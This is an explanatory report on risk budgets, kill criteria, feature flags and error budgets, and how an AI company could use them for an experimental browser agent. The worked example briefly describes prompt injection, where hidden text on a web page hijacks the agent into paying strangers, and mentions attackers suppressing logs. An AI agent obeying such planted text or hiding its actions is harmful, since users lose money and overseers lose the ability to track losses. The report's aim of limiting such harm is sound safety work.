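# Risk budgets and kill criteria for experimental AI features

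## What are risk budgets and kill criteria, and why would an AI company use them?

A risk budget is the maximum harm, or probability of harm, that a company will accept from a product feature over a stated period before it must cut back or stop the feature's use. A kill criterion is a condition, set before launch, that requires the company to withdraw the feature if it is met. Both are types of stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for ending an experiment, a drug trial or a project. AI companies could use them to release experimental features (new capabilities, product functions or usage policies whose risks are not yet well understood) while limiting the harm those features can cause.

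### A browser agent as the working example

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant wants to add a browser agent, which opens web pages and fills in forms for a user, and buys things with the user's card. Asked for a train ticket, the agent will usually buy the right one, but sometimes it will buy two or book the wrong day. Occasionally it will open a page with hidden text written to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection, and will pay a stranger. The company's tests can show that these failures happen, but give only a rough idea of how often they will happen in public use.

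The company therefore offers the agent to 20,000 volunteers for 90 days and sets limits in advance (all figures here are invented). The risk budget is $100,000 for the whole trial, counting any money that merchants and banks do not return, no matter who bears the loss. The compartment is the boundary that keeps one feature's users, permissions, harms and budget separate from those of other features. Here it admits only the volunteers, limits each purchase to $300 and keeps the agent away from the email and files that the assistant handles elsewhere. Under the kill criterion, the company withdraws the agent if, before day 90, losses reach $100,000 or hijacked pages have made it pay strangers in more than five confirmed cases. The kill switch is the technical means of turning the feature off, and a company can have one without having agreed when to use it. Here it is a setting on the company's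 servers that ends every running session within minutes.

The budget and the kill criterion overlap but differ. If $60,000 is gone by day 30, the company might make the rest of the budget last longer by lowering the purchase limit or making the agent ask before every order. The kill criterion allows no such adjustment. Its second half can also take effect when little of the budget has been used, since six hijacked payments might cost only a few hundred dollars and still reveal a security hole that criminals will soon find.

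A budget stated only as a sum is incomplete, because no company can guarantee that losses will stay below it. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which presents a method for releasing software in phases, therefore has the team fix two numbers in advance, a budget B and a risk tolerance δ. Written in terms of losses, the requirement is

P(total loss ≥ B) ≤ δ.

If B is $100,000 and δ is 5 percent, the company accepts at most a one-in-twenty chance that the trial will use up its budget.

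A separate risk budget for each feature matters because a combined total can hide one feature's excess. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, sets separate limits for a system's datasets, hardware and models, and notes that the total can look acceptable while one component is over its limit, because unused budget elsewhere offsets the excess. Likewise, if a company kept a single budget for all its products, a quarter with little harm from its translation tool would offset the harm from its agent's bad purchases. Some developers already separate features in part. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who make agentic products, eight described limiting which tools an agent could reach or how it could use them. Those limits restrict what the agent can do, and tracking its harm separately would be a further step.

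### Launching, expanding and withdrawing

Three decisions about the agent often run together in discussion, although the company makes them at different times and on different evidence.

| Decision | What the company has to go on | Condition for the browser agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Its own tests | No wrong purchase in 1,000 test orders | If the agent fails, it stays in the laboratory |
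| Expand | Losses and complaints among 20,000 volunteers | Less than half the budget gone by day 45 | If the agent fails, it stays with the volunteers |
| Withdraw | All losses to date | $100,000 lost, or more than five hijacked payments, before day 90 | If either occurs, everyone loses the agent |

A company usually expands a feature through a staged rollout, releasing a change to growing shares of users and checking the results before each increase. These checks include guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not worsen even if it improves its target measure. For instance, the agent might double the number of errands that users complete but also increase the number of disputed card payments. Companies often expand or withdraw a feature with a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of software on or off for chosen users without new code. The flag can also serve as the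 kill switch. A rollback is a smaller step than withdrawal because it returns users to the version before a change, such as last week's agent, instead of removing the agent entirely.

Companies seem to prepare far more thoroughly to launch features than to withdraw them. *The case for kill criteria in product management* (Mind the Product, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that every product team its writer had worked with kept a launch checklist, but almost all fell silent when asked which metric, at what level, would make them pull a feature after launch. This is one practitioner's recollection, not a survey, but the difference is plausible. Before launch, a refusal delays the feature. After launch, users rely on the agent, the revenue forecast includes it, and colleagues have staked their reputations on it.

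Companies also withdraw products without having set any criterion, because bad press has made them too embarrassing to keep. Users may not notice the difference, but it is crucial for judging whether advance rules work. Public criticism can end a product that stayed within its limits, and outsiders may never hear that a product broke its rule.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of the three main sources is the stage gate. Robert Cooper, a scholar of product development, devised the Stage-Gate system in the mid-1980s, according to an interview in Five is' *Stage-Gate* (2013). It divides the process from idea to launch into stages, typically five, with a gate before each one. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a gate as a quality check and a "Go/Kill" or investment decision. His *Perspective third-generation new product processes* traces the approach back to a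 NASA-based process of the 1960s. It also criticizes the gated systems of its day as slow and bureaucratic, and proposes "fuzzy gates" that depend on the situation. The field still faces a trade-off, because reviewers who can relax a gate waste less time on pointless checks but can also approve a project because they have grown fond of it. Stage gates apply before launch, so they offer little help with an agent that already has users.

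Annie Duke, a former professional poker player and the author of *Quit* (2022), did much to popularize the phrase "kill criteria". Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* reports that her usual template combines a date with a condition: if by a certain day I have or have not reached a certain state, I quit. Notes on an interview with Duke at Coaching for Leaders describe this as "both a state and a date". In poker, she used a loss limit that required her to leave the table once she was down $2,000. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a leaflet to which Duke contributed, applies the idea to products, with the team continuing unless it misses given benchmarks within two months.

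Duke recommends deciding early because of escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue a failing course of action after receiving evidence that it is failing. She adds that quitting on time usually feels like quitting too early. When the browser agent's losses reach $100,000, for example, the engineers will have a fix nearly ready, and it may even be good. The company wrote its criterion weeks earlier, when nobody had a fix to argue for. Duke's advice comes from poker and business, and it does not establish that managers obey the criteria they write. A poker player who ignores her limit also loses her own money, whereas much of what the agent loses belongs to users, who had no say in the size of the budget. This is a real objection to letting a company set its own limit on harm, and it gives outsiders a reason to ask what that limit is.

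The third source concerns AI directly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with the evaluation organisation METR, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have safeguards Y in place by the time a model shows a dangerous capability X, and to delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that advice, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Because tests are imprecise, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model comes near the capability. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, and has since joined Anthropic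 to work on its policy of this kind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

AI companies adopted this idea in frontier safety policies. These published rules specify which dangerous capabilities require particular safeguards or a halt. The first policy appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

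Karnofsky's article also gives a reason not to use advance commitments for something like the browser agent. It argues that if-then commitments suit a small number of catastrophes that a developer can prevent, but that harms that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and it may be better to notice them and react. Thousands of mistaken purchases are this kind of harm. A budget partly answers the objection because the company doesn't need to predict which orders will go wrong. It only needs to keep a running total and decide in advance what total is too much. The budget still won't include harms that nobody thought to count.

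### Why testing before launch is not enough

A tester of ordinary software can list the cases that matter, run each one and expect the same result next time, but an AI feature may handle the same request well today and badly tomorrow. The Mind the Product piece gives the example of a generated response that is appropriate 98 percent of the time and harmful the other 2 percent, which would barely change an average score. Even a perfect test record leaves room for errors. If the browser agent completes 1,000 test orders without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, using the standard 95 percent confidence bound. If 20,000 volunteers each placed five orders a week, that rate would mean 300 wrong purchases a week. At $50 lost on each, the budget would be gone in less than seven weeks.

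That calculation assumes that the public will use the agent as the testers did, but some people will use it for other things, such as bidding in auctions or filling in visa applications. Conventional risk management requires a complete list of what a system will do before anyone approves it, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this model does not work for agents with a broad scope. Many never leave the experimental phase, because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour that they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's permitted actions until it fits an ordinary assessment, which removes many of its uses. Perhaps the best commercial argument for a risk budget is that it lets assessors approve a limited group of users and a maximum loss instead of a full list of behaviours.

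The agent also shares its underlying model with the company's other features. An update meant to make the chat assistant more helpful may also make the agent buy more readily, and a new form of prompt injection can affect thousands of sessions at once. Limits on single purchases do not cap the combined loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. When a price alert reached all the agents at once, every order stayed within its own limit, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. When the agents drew on one shared account that refused further orders once it was full, no run exceeded the limit.

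A cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses, so Mohammadi charges each action with the loss likely to remain after refunds and other remedies, instead of counting incidents. The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which halted all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended 3 percent over the limit when the breaker had instant information, but reached 2.2 times the limit when its information was fifty time steps old. Kill criteria can have the same problem with delay. A browser agent's users may discover a wrong charge only on their monthly statement, so a company that waits for confirmed losses of $100,000 will probably have lost more by the time it acts. It can set the trigger lower, or deduct an estimated loss from the budget before each order goes through. The second option depends on good estimates, and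 Mohammadi calls conservative pricing of linked losses the central open problem.

### Has any AI company published such a budget?

A short search of the web and research preprints in late 2026 found no AI company that has published a numerical risk budget for a single feature, though some may keep such figures internally. The published rules mostly cover whole models. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by the phase of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release.

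Companies rarely set numbers for models either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a product of severity and probability. None set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). xAI did quantify severity for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but that figure doesn't specify how likely such an event may be before the company must act. Several companies have since revised their policies, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the newer versions still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

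A company that wanted a risk budget for its browser agent would therefore have to combine methods from related practices. It could take the probability from phased-release methods and the form of the kill criterion, a state and a date, from Duke. The closest existing model for the budget is the error budget, which software engineering teams have long used to cap the number of failures a service may have in a period.

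## How do feature flags, staged rollouts and error budgets work, and do software companies obey them?

Software companies can budget for failures because they rarely release a change to all users at once. Several have documented their feature flags, staged rollouts and error budgets in detail, and a few have published figures on what their teams do when a release goes badly.

### A release behind a flag, step by step

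The travel site Booking.com puts almost every product change behind a flag, which is a check in the code that runs the new feature if the flag is on for a user and the old one if it is off. Iskra and Vermeer (2019), in *How we use online controlled experiments at Booking.com to release new features*, explain that new flags start switched off, so engineers can install code on every server without changing what any user sees. The team that built the feature turns the flag on later, and can turn it off within seconds without undoing anyone else's work.

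*Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags* sets out the next steps at GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and test code. An engineer first turns the flag on in two environments that customers don't use, and can then turn it on for GitLab's own staff. For the public release, an engineer who is unsure of the risk should go to 1, 10, 25, 50, 75 and finally 100 percent of users, waiting from a few minutes to several days between steps. The starting percentage depends on how soon a problem would show and how many people it would affect. A job that runs a few times a day can start at 25 or 50 percent, because a smaller share would produce too little evidence. GitLab started one change with a high potential impact at about 0.1 percent.

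To pick the 25 percent, the server joins the flag's name to the user's identification number, turns the result into a large number with a fixed formula, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100,000. Users whose remainder is below 25,000 get the feature. Each user therefore gets the same result at every check, and a different flag selects a different quarter of the users. GitLab has deprecated an older method that drew a new random number at each check, because a user could switch between the old and new versions partway through a request. A compartment for an AI feature needs the same stability, because if the browser agent's users changed from hour to hour, the company could not tell whose losses to count against the agent's budget.

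Engineers then compare the small group, which Google calls the canary after the birds miners used to detect gas, with everyone else, called the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20 percent of requests. If 5 percent of traffic goes to that version, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which limits the harm to users but makes the fault hard to see on a graph of total errors. Engineers therefore plot the two versions separately. If the canary's error rate moves too far from the control's, the system pauses and rolls back the release or alerts a person. Google warns against the simpler method of replacing the old version entirely and comparing the service before and after, since something else may have changed between the two periods.

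In one of GitLab's examples, an engineer turned on a flag at 09:46, and the service's Apdex score, a standard measure of how many requests finish fast enough to satisfy users, began to fall. The engineer turned the flag off 45 minutes later, at 10:31, and the score recovered, but this depended on somebody watching the right graph. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a system that waited 60 minutes after releasing to the first of three regions so that staff could stop a bad version. Many bad versions still reached the third region because nobody had noticed a problem.

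Some companies therefore stop bad releases automatically. For the first three minutes after any release, Booking.com's "circuit breaker" checks for a severe rise in errors about four times a second and aborts the release if it finds one. It stopped one feature within a second, after 47 percent of the users who reached the new code got errors. Testing hundreds of times in a row without a statistical correction makes false alarms more likely, so the engineers set a very strict threshold. When Iskra and Vermeer wrote, the breaker had stopped only one experiment by mistake. The engineers switch it off after three minutes because false alarms would become too common if it ran much longer, and the product team then decides whether to stop the release.

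Airbnb's version runs for longer but lets more problems through. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes a system called Safe Deploys that widens an experiment in stages during its first 24 hours. It shuts the experiment down if an important metric falls by more than 20 percent and the fall is very unlikely to be chance (an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less). A change that cut bookings by 10 percent would not trigger a shutdown, so Airbnb's staff would have to catch it later from slower, more thorough results.

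### Google's error budget

A feature flag controls one change, while an error budget covers everything that goes wrong with a service. The budget is the share of requests that can fail without the service missing its service level objective (SLO), which is the share it should handle successfully. In the standard example, from Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9 percent target and 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. An afternoon with 500 failures would use half the budget.

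Google's *Implementing SLOs* advises against a target of 100 percent because a service that may never fail can never change. Changes are the most common cause of outages, and Thurgood puts their share at roughly 70 percent. Developers want to release new features and reliability engineers want to prevent outages, and the error budget gives both groups a number to base their arguments on. Roth's earlier *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (2015) also presented the budget as a way to settle the tension between innovation and reliability. The budget can also allow faster releases. When a service meets its target with little effort and its customers are happy, one of Google's suggestions is to relax the release process.

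The example policy covers an invented online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target, except for security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, for which everyone drops other work. During the halt, the team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget, but it may continue developing features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget requires a postmortem (a written analysis of what went wrong) with at least one top-priority fix. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

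The freeze that follows an overspent error budget stops new versions but leaves the existing one running, which makes sense when new versions cause most of the failures. In this report's terms, an overspent error budget blocks expansion but is not a kill criterion. If a company applied the same policy to a browser agent that was buying the wrong tickets, it would stop improving the agent but let it keep making those purchases.

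Google's own staff treat even this limited penalty as negotiable. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call a freeze a last resort. A team that uses up a month's budget in one day would have to stop releasing for a month, and they write that "in practice, this may not be acceptable". They suggest milder responses, such as raising the share of working time spent on reliability from 5 percent to 50 percent. They also describe a "silver bullet", which lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. To keep its use rare, the company counts each one as a failure and requires a postmortem. Freezes also create a backlog when developers keep writing features, and Google expects an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze ends.

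The policy and the target can also change. If a service runs out of error budget and not everyone agrees to apply the policy, Google advises renegotiating it. If a service misses its target but takes little effort to run and has satisfied customers, Google advises loosening the target. That second rule is reasonable for a game, where the satisfied customers are the same people who experience the failures, but it would be a poor one for an agent whose users are delighted while merchants absorb the disputed payments.

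GitLab applies error budgets feature by feature, which brings them closer to separate compartments of risk. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95 percent availability, which allows about 20 minutes of failure every 28 days, and counts each error against the group that owns the feature. A group that exceeds its budget must commit to improving reliability and put that ahead of new features. After three consecutive months over budget, GitLab may restrict the feature further.

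Groups can ask for exceptions, for example when a significant business goal has temporarily become the highest priority. A director of product and a senior infrastructure manager must both approve them. The handbook lists one group with a relaxed target of 99.79 percent, or about 85 minutes, with the business reason and a review date of 30 April 2026. An AI company could benefit from copying this, because an exception with a reason and an end date is much easier to challenge than one a manager grants in a meeting.

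### What happens when a release breaches a limit

Neither Google's example policy nor GitLab's handbook gives the number of teams that overspent their error budgets and then stopped releasing. Companies that run many controlled experiments have published more, but their figures are easy to misread. A team can only disobey a rule that requires something of it, and the rules described here differ greatly in what they require.

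| Rule | What sets it off | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com's circuit breaker | A severe rise in errors within three minutes | The system stops the feature |
| Airbnb's Safe Deploys | A fall of more than 20 percent in a metric within 24 hours | The system stops the experiment |
| Google's example error budget | More errors than the budget allows in four weeks | The team halts releases, apart from exempt fixes |
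| GitLab's error budgets | More than 20 minutes of failure in 28 days | The group puts reliability ahead of features |
| Airbnb's guardrails | Harm to an important metric, or too little data to rule it out | Affected teams review the launch |
| Spotify's guardrails | A significant decline in a protected metric | The platform does not recommend the launch, and the team decides |

Airbnb uses guardrails because a team can improve its own numbers at another team's expense. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an experiment in which a team stopped showing the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but guests' review ratings fell. Airbnb's system flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a set percentage, if there is too little data to measure such a fall, or if one of the most sensitive metrics, such as revenue, shows a statistically significant decline,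 however small.

InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), citing the Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, reports that the system flags about 25 experiments a month and that about five of them are eventually stopped. The other 20 launches broke no rule, because a breach triggers a review by the teams it affects, and those reviews took place. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people at Airbnb judge breaches than of whether they obey rules. When they are free to decide after a review, they go ahead about four times out of five.

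Teams may often be right to overrule these alarms. PostHog, which sells experiment software, calculates that a change with no effect will set off a false alarm about 14 percent of the time if a team watches three guardrails, and 40 percent of the time if it watches ten. Some of Airbnb's 25 flags may also mean only that the experiment needed to run longer. But when a limit produces many false alarms, people can easily justify overruling it even when the alarm is real. Google similarly warns that operators start to ignore or disable canary checks when the metrics are noisy.

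Spotify rolls back 42 percent of its experiments, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026), but the article describes that figure in two ways. It first attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics that detected a decline. A few paragraphs later, it says the 42 percent covers experiments that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". The second definition is broader because it includes features that did no measurable harm but didn't improve the target metric. The two definitions could produce very different rollback rates. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that about a third of experiments at Microsoft had positive results, a third neutral and a third negative. A company with the same results would roll back about a third of its experiments under Rydberg's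 first definition and two thirds under the second.

Spotify also sells the platform that produces these rollbacks, and the post's introduction ends with an offer of a free trial. Even if the figure is exact, it doesn't show how often teams obey the guardrails, because that would require knowing how many experiments breached one and went ahead anyway. Such launches are possible. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains that the platform won't recommend shipping after a significant decline, and Rydberg calls the choice between a better target metric and a worse guardrail "a judgment call". Still, the post is some evidence that a large company can routinely discard finished work, at least while a feature is still an experiment.

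Bing, Microsoft's search engine, provides the best-documented case of a company overruling its own experiment results. Microsoft added a third pane to the results page for content from Facebook and Twitter. Kohavi and Thomke say it cost more than $25 million to develop and produced negligible gains in engagement and revenue. Ronny Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, gave more detail in a webinar summarized by GrowthBook, another seller of experiment software. According to that summary, about 100 engineers had worked on the pane, and Microsoft released it to all users because managers considered it strategic, even though the experiments had failed to show value. Many more experiments failed over the following year, and Microsoft then removed the pane at significant further cost.

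The pane was useless rather than dangerous, so the case doesn't show how Microsoft would have responded to evidence of harm. Neither account mentions a rule, set in advance, that would have required its removal. The case does show how much a launch changes the decision. A flat result was a reason not to release the pane, but once it was released, it took another year of flat results to remove it.

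Kohavi lists the arguments he has heard for releasing a feature with flat results: it isn't hurting anyone, the team's morale depends on it, later work will build on it, and it is strategic. The claim that it isn't hurting anyone is a statistical error, because an experiment that finds no significant harm may have had too few users to detect it. He suggests answering the argument about later work by asking whether the company would ever roll the feature back once the old version was gone.

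Written rules can make such arguments harder to win. Luke Sonnet of GrowthBook described one from Twitter, where the main measure was daily users. The team shipped a feature if that number rose significantly and rolled it back if the number fell or the result was unclear. Rolling back after an unclear result puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. His example includes no figures on how often teams followed the rule.

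*Meta-experiments* (Mueller, 2024) reports a randomized test at Booking.com that gives firmer evidence on a narrower question. It covered teams whose experiments, after a week, had too few users to give a reliable answer. Some teams received an alert with a button that corrected the settings, and others did not. About 40 percent of those alerted clicked on it, and the share of experiments with enough users rose by 10 percentage points. The proportion of features that teams went on to release did not change measurably. Mueller thinks the benefit may be overstated, because some teams ran several experiments and came to rely on the alerts. The reminder persuaded a minority of teams to follow a rule about good testing, which is much easier than giving up a feature.

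Defaults appear to work better than reminders. Lin and colleagues expected resistance to Safe Deploys, partly because teams would have to give up control over when to stop an experiment. A year after Airbnb turned the system on by default, it covered more than 85 percent of experiment starts and had helped to prevent dozens of incidents. These figures come from the engineers who built the system and don't include a comparison group. It is still plausible that the default helped, because a team that wants to avoid an automatic stop has to opt out before it knows its feature is in trouble.

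### When the kill switch causes the outage

All these rules depend on the company being able to turn a feature off safely. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, broke part of its own service by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explained how this happened in a report published the same day.

Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. The fix required Cloudflare's servers to hold more of each incoming request in memory, and the engineers released that change gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the increase. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with a kill switch that sends its instructions to every server within seconds instead of gradually.

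Cloudflare had used the switch successfully many times, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The software skipped the rule, as it should have, and then looked for the results that the rule would have produced. Because there were none, the servers began returning errors. The bug had been in the code for years. The errors affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

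Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a change that reached the whole network at once. It had told customers that it would prevent a repetition but had not finished that work when the second outage happened. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from two weeks after the second outage, acknowledges that changes to settings skipped the checks applied to new software. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system reversed the release automatically if something looked wrong. The plan extends these checks to settings and requires every team that owns a service to define beforehand which metrics indicate failure and how to respond. Cloudflare also found that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages.

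Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by a self-described "huge fan" of kill switches, concludes that every safety mechanism adds complexity and therefore new ways to fail. One remedy is to practise using the kill switch. A company could turn its browser agent off for a few hundred volunteers while nothing is wrong, and see what happens to an order that the agent has paid for but not yet confirmed. Cloudflare's other remedy, a gradual rollout, is harder to apply to an emergency stop, because the harmful feature keeps running for some users until the rollout is complete. A rehearsal avoids most of this conflict between caution and speed, since it finds faults when there is no emergency.

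### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ordinary software usually reports its own failures. When a web server cannot answer a request, it returns a numbered error code, and a program can count these codes four times a second. But when a browser agent books a train for the wrong day, every server records a success. Only someone who knows which day the user wanted can identify the error. Google concedes that the definition of a "problem" isn't always objective even in ordinary software, such as when a request takes 10 percent longer. With an AI feature, this uncertainty affects the most important failures.

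Companies can fall back on indirect measures, but these can mislead. A bug at Bing once made the search results terrible, and queries per user rose by 10 percent and advertising revenue by 30 percent because people had to keep searching. An AI assistant that gives poor answers could likewise receive more messages. A two-week experiment on an AI chatbot cannot measure what a customer is worth over the long run, according to the GrowthBook webinar, so the company has to rely on signs such as how often people return or copy an answer. Those signs concern the product's value, and harm may be even harder to infer from them, since a user who copies confident but wrong medical advice would count as satisfied.

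How quickly a failure shows up matters just as much. Booking.com's automatic protection lasts three minutes and Airbnb's lasts a day, and both are useful because serious software faults tend to show up almost immediately. Some AI failures do too, and a company could reasonably stop its agent automatically if payments to unfamiliar accounts suddenly tripled. But if wrong purchases appear only on monthly statements, a staged rollout on GitLab's schedule could reach every user before anyone notices them.

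Software failures are also mostly reversible. Iskra and Vermeer expect a user who meets a broken feature to lose one page view before the circuit breaker acts, and Cloudflare's traffic was back to normal a minute after engineers began to reverse the change. But a shop that was offline for those 25 minutes may have lost sales for good, and GitLab takes extra precautions with flags that control how the system writes data. When an agent spends money and sends messages, its failures are usually irreversible, because turning it off prevents further payments to strangers but doesn't recover the money it has already sent.

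The way an error budget counts failures depends on these properties. In Google's illustration, each failed request counts as one error against a budget of 1,000. Counting failures equally is reasonable when most of them delay a user by a few seconds, but a hijacked payment and a duplicate train ticket do different amounts of harm. The freeze also depends on these properties, because it assumes that a service will recover if left alone. An agent can get worse without any new release if criminals discover a new way to hijack it. An error budget also refills as failures more than four weeks old drop out of the calculation, so the team can start releasing again even though users have not got back the money they lost.

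## How is a separate risk budget for one feature calculated?

Unlike an error budget, a budget for harm has to allow for how much damage each failure does. The usual starting point is expected harm:

expected harm = exposure × rate × severity.

Exposure is the number of times the feature could do harm, the rate is the chance of harm each time, and severity is the average damage when harm occurs. The browser agent's volunteers will each place five orders a week, or almost 1.3 million orders in total over 90 days. If the agent gets 1 order in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs $50 after refunds, the expected harm is about $64,000. That is within the trial's $100,000 budget, but an error rate of 2 in 1,000 would put the expected harm over it.

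*CENTRY* gives the general version, which multiplies the harm of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The shorter formula is easier to use but can mislead when its factors get worse together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes multiplying similar factors for AI agents and warns that a capable attacker suppresses logs and hinders repairs, so a company recovers least when its losses are greatest. It also recommends measuring what an agent could reach under attack, including through permissions it doesn't normally use. If the browser agent can open a page of saved bank details, the calculation should include those details even if no volunteer has ever asked the agent to use them.

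### Choosing a unit

Incidents are the easiest unit to count, and a company can weight them by severity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) does this and sets a budget per 1,000 requests for each use of an AI system. A system is "healthy" if it has used less than half its budget and "breached" if it has used more than all of it, with two warning bands in between. But a budget per 1,000 requests limits only the rate of harm. If the volunteers doubled their orders, the agent could do twice as much damage without using any more of its budget, so a trial with a fixed allowance also needs a limit on total harm.

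A company can add up different kinds of loss by expressing them all in money. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies this idea to single actions, using a reserve like an insurer's. If a cautious estimate of an action's possible loss exceeds the remaining reserve, the system chooses a safer action or refers the decision to a person. This method suits purchases, which already have prices, better than a leaked medical diagnosis, for which somebody must first decide the cost.

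For rare and severe harms, the budget can be a probability. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer limits of the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". Where developers can't put a number on severity, they can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example to at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

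Every budget also needs a time period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation sets its limits per flight hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year, and that a shorter period requires a lower limit. A 1 percent chance of a serious incident each quarter adds up to a nearly 4 percent chance over a year.

### Sizing each stage of a release

Expected harm is an average, so a company that sets it equal to the whole budget will overspend about half the time. Yufan Li, Jialiang Mao and Iavor Bojinov show in *Balancing Risk and Reward* how to size each stage of a release so that the probability of using up the budget, which they call the risk of ruin, stays within the tolerance δ.

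At each stage, the company randomly gives the feature to some users and leaves the rest as a control group. The loss is how much worse off the users with the feature are than they would have been without it. The company can't observe how those users would have done without the feature, so it estimates this from the control group.

The company then divides δ among the stages. If Δₜ is the risk of ruin allowed at stage t, the chance of getting through all T stages within budget is at least the product of the separate chances, so the company needs

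1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ.

Dividing a 5 percent tolerance equally among ten stages gives 0.51 percent each. The company can also ration the budget by setting a limit bₜ on the total loss by the end of stage t. Setting bₜ below B in early stages reserves part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if engineers expect to improve the feature.

To size the next stage, the company uses the results so far to predict the total loss if m more users get the feature. The prediction has a mean L(m) and a standard deviation s(m). The company picks the largest m for which

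L(m) + z × s(m) ≤ bₜ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability Δₜ. For 0.51 percent, z is about 2.57. The condition reduces to a quadratic equation, so a computer can solve it directly without simulating thousands of possible releases. The method never gives the feature to more than half of a stage's users, because two equal groups give the most informative comparison. If no positive m meets the condition, m is zero and the release pauses.

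Two kinds of uncertainty make up s(m). Users' results vary, but much of that variation averages out in a large group. The company is also unsure of the feature's average effect, and an error in that estimate applies to every user in the same direction, so doubling the group doubles the possible loss. This second kind of uncertainty is the main reason early stages have to be small.

The paper's simulations use ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 units of loss, a 5 percent tolerance and almost no prior knowledge of the feature's effect. With these settings, the formula gives a first stage of 13 users. If the feature causes an average loss of 1 unit per user, and every stage's results match that average exactly, the next four stages have 139, 139, 35 and 9 users. The second stage is more than ten times the size of the first, even though the first group did worse than the control group,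 because the company now knows that the harm is close to 1 unit per user rather than 30. Later stages shrink as the budget runs down. The release almost stops at an estimated loss of 335 units, and the remaining 165 are a margin for uncertainty in that estimate.

That margin helps to explain the simulation results. Li, Mao and Bojinov ran the method 5,000 times for each of several kinds of data, and in four of them the budget ran out about 1.2 percent of the time, well below the 5 percent tolerance. In another, the feature's effect got worse at every stage, and the risk of ruin exceeded the tolerance because the method predicts each stage from earlier ones. An AI company should take that failure seriously, because if criminals discover a new way to hijack the browser agent in week six, the method will rely on results from the first five weeks and make the next stage too large.

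The method's guarantee is exact only if outcomes are normally distributed around a constant average. It holds approximately for other outcomes if they are independent, the effect doesn't worsen and the company doesn't underestimate how much results vary. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), which applies a similar limit to cumulative harms such as drug toxicity, explains that the tolerance sets how often a budget may be overrun across a population of cases. Even when the conditions above hold, the tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee that any one release will stay within its budget. The paper also reports that the limit doesn't improve on a naive rule at every budget.

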